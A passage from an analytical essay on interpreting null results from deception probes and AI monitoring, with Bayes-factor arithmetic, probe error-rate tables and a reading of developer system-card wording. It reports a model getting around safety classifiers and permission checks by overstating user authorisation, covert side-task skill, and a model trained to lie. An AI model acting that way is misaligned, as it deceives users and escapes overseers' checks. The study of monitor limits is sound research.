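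Noël also scored four sizes of Qwen2.5 with every direction. The correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the pair of framings. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding test questions hardly makes the ranking of models more reliable. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking takes about nine prompt pairs, on the generous assumption that models differ as much as published scores suggest. These estimates are based on four models, and the numbers changed when Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families, though the pattern held. Noël presents this as a finding about the measurement and leaves open whether models represent being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports a related failure, in which probes responded to the format of benchmark questions and did not generalise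 to free-form prompts.

The choice of prompts used to train a probe can make the truth seem absent from a model when it is still readable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted a truth probe on the ally trials alone. On rival trials, the probe's AUC was 0.006.

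The probe's poor result on rival trials does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The probe was fitted on ally trials, where the true bit and the correct move in the game are always the same, so it could have learned either one. On rival trials they are opposites. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial read the true bit with an AUC of 1.000, though they had about twice as much training data and may have been reading a copy of the bit left over from the prompt. The truth was still readable, but Jayabahu does not claim that the model used it.

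### How much a null result should count

Some interpretability researchers doubt that searching a network can prove the absence of deception. Their tools miss features and explain only part of what a model does, so a search could miss deception that is there. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a network, or even 99.99%, would be enough. These researchers are more hopeful that the tools can show that a model *is* misaligned.

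The usual reply is that a test does not have to be conclusive to be useful. An imperfect probe is cheap, and it adds evidence as long as it does better than chance and its mistakes differ from those of other checks. How much evidence a null result adds depends on how probable it is with and without the property:

weight of a null = P(null if the property is absent) / P(null if the property is present) = (1 − false-positive rate) / (1 − power)

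The weight of a null result here is a Bayes factor that uses only whether the test was significant. If the test has 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a null result has a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.70 = 1.36 in favour of honesty. If deception and honesty were equally likely beforehand, the probability of honesty rises to about 58%. An initial 10% probability of deception falls to 7.6%.

The table applies the formula to that test and to probes with published error rates. The agent probe comes from *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using AI agents, and the hidden-goal probe comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues.

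| Test | Cases detected | False positives | Weight of a null | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 30% power | 30% | 5% | 1.4 | 58 to 42 |
| Agent probe, strict threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 1.2 | 55 to 45 |
| Agent probe, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 2.3 | 69 to 31 |
| Hidden-goal probe | 94% | 3% | 16 | 94 to 6 |

At the strict threshold, a negative result from the agent probe is weaker evidence of absence than a null result from a test with 30% power, even though the probe's AUC is 0.979. The weights of evidence for this probe are upper limits, because *AgentDecept* counts false positives per turn and detections per trajectory, and a trajectory has many turns. The probe read the hidden states of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed transcripts of Gemini agents. The probe's signal therefore came from the text, and its error rates may not hold for deception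 that leaves no trace in the text.

An auditor needs to know a probe's power to detect the kind of deception that matters, but researchers can measure power only on examples they can label. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a probe with 90% power on known cases works equally well on real strategic deception, and a 50% chance that it detects such deception only 5% of the time, which is its false-positive rate. The probability of a null from a deceptive model is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. An honest model produces a null with probability 0.95, so the null is about 1.8 times as likely from an honest model as from a deceptive one. Even if the probe never missed a known case, this ratio would be only 2. Once a probe works well on the labelled examples, uncertainty about whether it transfers limits the evidence more than its remaining errors do.

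Null results from several weak tests can together be strong evidence of absence. Ten independent nulls, each from a test with 30% power, have a combined weight of about 21, which moves even odds to about 95 to 5. But ten probes trained on the same role-play dataset are likely to fail for the same reason, so their combined weight may be little more than that of one.

### How developers word their null results

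Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 says, "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals". This could mean that Anthropic believes the model has no such goals, or only that it has no reason to believe it does. The same passage adds that Anthropic does not think the model's capacity for deception is great enough to invalidate the evidence. This is a claim about the power of the tests, since a model able to defeat them would produce a null result whether or not it had such goals. The report rates the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

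*Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, summarises a search for misaligned goals that included the model's internals. It lists "no coherent misaligned goals found", but also reports that interpretability tools regularly detected representations of concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. A claim that the model "does not represent deception" would therefore have been false, despite the null result on goals.

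Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported a null result from monitoring the model's behaviour: "Monitoring surfaced no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion." In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported that monitoring had found no sandbagging, no "overtly malicious actions" and no "long-horizon strategic deception or oversight evasion". Both statements describe what monitoring found, without claiming that the behaviour never happened.

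The September wording is also narrower. With the qualifiers "overtly" and "long-horizon", it does not rule out the cases the same monitoring caught in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and not pursuing any independent goal, a kind of judgement about motive that Smith and colleagues consider hard to verify.

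Neither summary gives the share of deceptive acts that the monitoring would catch. If the monitoring found no deception in n independent completions, the rule of three puts the rate of *detectable* deception below about 3/n. If it catches only 30% of deceptive acts, the limit on the true rate rises to about 10/n. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A null result from monitoring this model should therefore count as weaker evidence against deception than a null result from a model that hides its actions badly.

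Anthropic rated the alignment risk "very low" in July and "low" in September. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, although monitoring had found no sandbagging in either model.
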